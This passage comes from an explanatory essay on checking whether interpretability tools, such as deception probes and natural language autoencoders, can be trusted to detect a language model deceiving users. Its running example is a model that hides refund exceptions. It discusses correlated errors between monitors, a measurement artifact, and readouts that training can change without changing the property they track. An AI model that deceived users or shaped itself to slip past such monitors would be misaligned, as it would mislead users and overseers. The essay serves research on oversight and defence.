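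The researchers collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which would change the model's behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, since Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and several of his colleagues had worked on natural language autoencoders.

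Their explanation is that a planted quirk shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually there already, and the auditor needs to know that it was the cause. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

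However, finding a hidden goal and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks, so some of the contrast may come from the task rather than the planting. A decoder could describe an activation correctly without helping anyone predict an edit's effect. The objection still seems right about most existing tests. Finding a planted goal is weak evidence that a tool would find a natural one, but we have little reason to trust a tool with anything subtler if it misses a crudely planted goal.

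### When does a second tool add evidence?

If the developer can't find enough natural cases of deception to test her probe, she might look for a second tool that agrees with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the probe is right if both tools tend to make the same mistakes.

In the refund case, the odds of deception were 1 to 999 before anyone looked at the score, and a score of 0.97 raised them to 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. Suppose a second probe is equally good, so it also flags 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, its agreement multiplies the odds by 90 again, raising them to 8,100 to 999, a probability of about 89%. If it makes exactly the same errors, it flags the same transcripts as the first probe, so its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at about 8%.

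In every 100,000 transcripts, the first probe flags 90 deceptive and 999 honest ones. An independent second probe would also flag 81 of those deceptive transcripts but only about 10 of the honest ones. Most real pairs of probes probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. If the second probe still flagged 81 of the deceptive transcripts but also flagged 20% of the honest ones, or about 200, a transcript flagged by both probes would have a 29% chance of being deceptive.

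Different kinds of tools aren't necessarily independent. A probe and a decoder that read the same activation may both respond to the topic of the conversation instead of the concept they are meant to measure. Agreement between different kinds of thermometers was good evidence of a common cause, but a probe and a decoder could agree because they share a mistake.

The developer can measure how often both probes raise a false alarm on the same answer. She could have the model answer 10,000 questions about an invented ticket with one simple rule, so that there is no exception to hide and a program can check every answer. Each probe should give about 100 false alarms on the honest answers, and independent probes would share about one of them. If they share 40, then when the second probe also flags an answer, the chance of deception rises only from 8% to about 17%.

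A better second source would go wrong for different reasons than the first. For example, someone who compares the model's reply with the pages it opened may overlook an exception, but is unlikely to accuse the model of deception just because the conversation involves money and bad news.

### A pattern that came from the measuring procedure

Repeated measurements can also agree because they share a flaw in the instrument. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes how such agreement misled him for four months. His "probe" is a procedure rather than a trained classifier: he arranges tokens in a ring and has a language model repeatedly replace each one with a token that fits its neighbours. He runs two rings that initially differ by one token and records whether the difference spreads or dies out.

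As he made the model's choices less random, differences began to die out at a sharp point. He could measure this point to three decimal places, and he took it for a property of the language model. But when the choices were least random, 81 of the 96 places in the ring held the same token, a line break. Differences were dying out because the ring was filling with line breaks. When he put one start-of-text token before the model's input, the frozen share of the ring fell from 74.4% to 24.1%.

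He now recommends testing a reading by changing the model while keeping the procedure fixed, then changing the procedure while keeping the model fixed. If the reading changes only with the procedure, it describes the procedure. Another of his readings passed this test. The rate at which differences grew went from −0.0185 to +0.0679 between two early points in one model's training, and the procedure was the same at both, so something in the model must have changed.

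The sharp transition seems to depend on the kind of model as well as the probe. Vera Zúñiga concludes that it comes from the probe and not from any language model, but GPT-2 Medium didn't fill its ring with one token under the same procedure. Still, if one extra token can remove most of the effect, it isn't the general property of language models that he first thought he had found.

He had also calibrated the procedure on a simple system whose behaviour theory predicts exactly, and his results matched the prediction in every cell. He still made a mistake later, when he checked one of his calculations on rings of 512 cells over 200 rounds but relied on it for rings of 96 cells over 40 rounds, and he had to retract the result. In another case, all the runs in a batch replaced tokens in the same random order, so they weren't independent. Treating them as independent made the uncertainty look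 about eight times smaller than it was and reversed his conclusion.

The developer could test her deception probe by using the same training examples to build probes for several unrelated models. If all the probes give high scores to the same refund answers that people have checked and found honest, the problem is probably in the training examples.

### Conditions for relying on a readout

A readout should meet five conditions before anyone treats it as more than a reason to look closer. For each one, the developer needs a test that her probe could fail:

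| Condition | Result that would show the refund probe doesn't meet it |
|---|---|
| It is accurate where the answer is known | It misses many planted omissions, or flags many answers that people have checked and found honest |
| It has a stated range of inputs | It does much worse than claimed on some kind of conversation within that range |
| Independent evidence agrees with it | The second source goes wrong on the same transcripts, or usually contradicts it |
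| It supports correct predictions made in advance | Someone who reads only the transcript predicts just as well |
| Someone checks it again after retraining | Its error rates on the known cases have changed |

The number of known cases limits what she can claim about accuracy. If the probe gives no false alarms on 300 honest answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, because a probe with that rate has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300. At the base rate in the refund case, a 1% false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. She would need about 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.1%. She should also use several training methods to plant omissions, because Szablewski and colleagues' results varied so much with the method.

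The range of inputs should be specific enough that people can tell when an input falls outside it, such as "conversations in English about fares, with up to 20 messages". Whoever validates the probe can then test it on conversations chosen at random from that range, and on some near its edges. Outside the range, reporting no score is safer than reporting a low one. A score of 0.04 on a Portuguese conversation looks reassuring but means very little if nobody has tested the probe in Portuguese.

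As with the neuron that responds to V shapes, an explanation deserves more trust if it predicted something. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain a strange behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data included prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases were published. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have given the models hints. Even so, the models could often guess the causes without the autoencoder, so these explanations are weaker evidence for the tool than they first appear.

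To test the refund probe, the developer could take 200 conversations in which an exception applied, 100 where the model mentioned it and 100 where it didn't. Before anyone checks the pages that the model opened, she uses the probe's scores to predict which replies left the exception out, and a colleague predicts the same thing from the transcripts alone. If the probe is right 160 times and the colleague 158 times, the probe adds almost nothing. If the colleague is right only 110 times, the probe provides information that people can't easily get from the text.

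The last condition applies to changes in the tool as well as in the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a fixed probe becomes outdated as a model's representations drift. It also describes how training a model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed information that a probe could previously read. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on all their tests of natural language autoencoders improved early in the decoders' training, but longer training could make some of them worse. So the developer should keep her known cases and rerun them whenever she updates the model or the probe, and add new ones in case the model has learned to handle the old ones differently. A readout used as a training target stops being independent evidence, because training can change the readout without changing the property it is named after.
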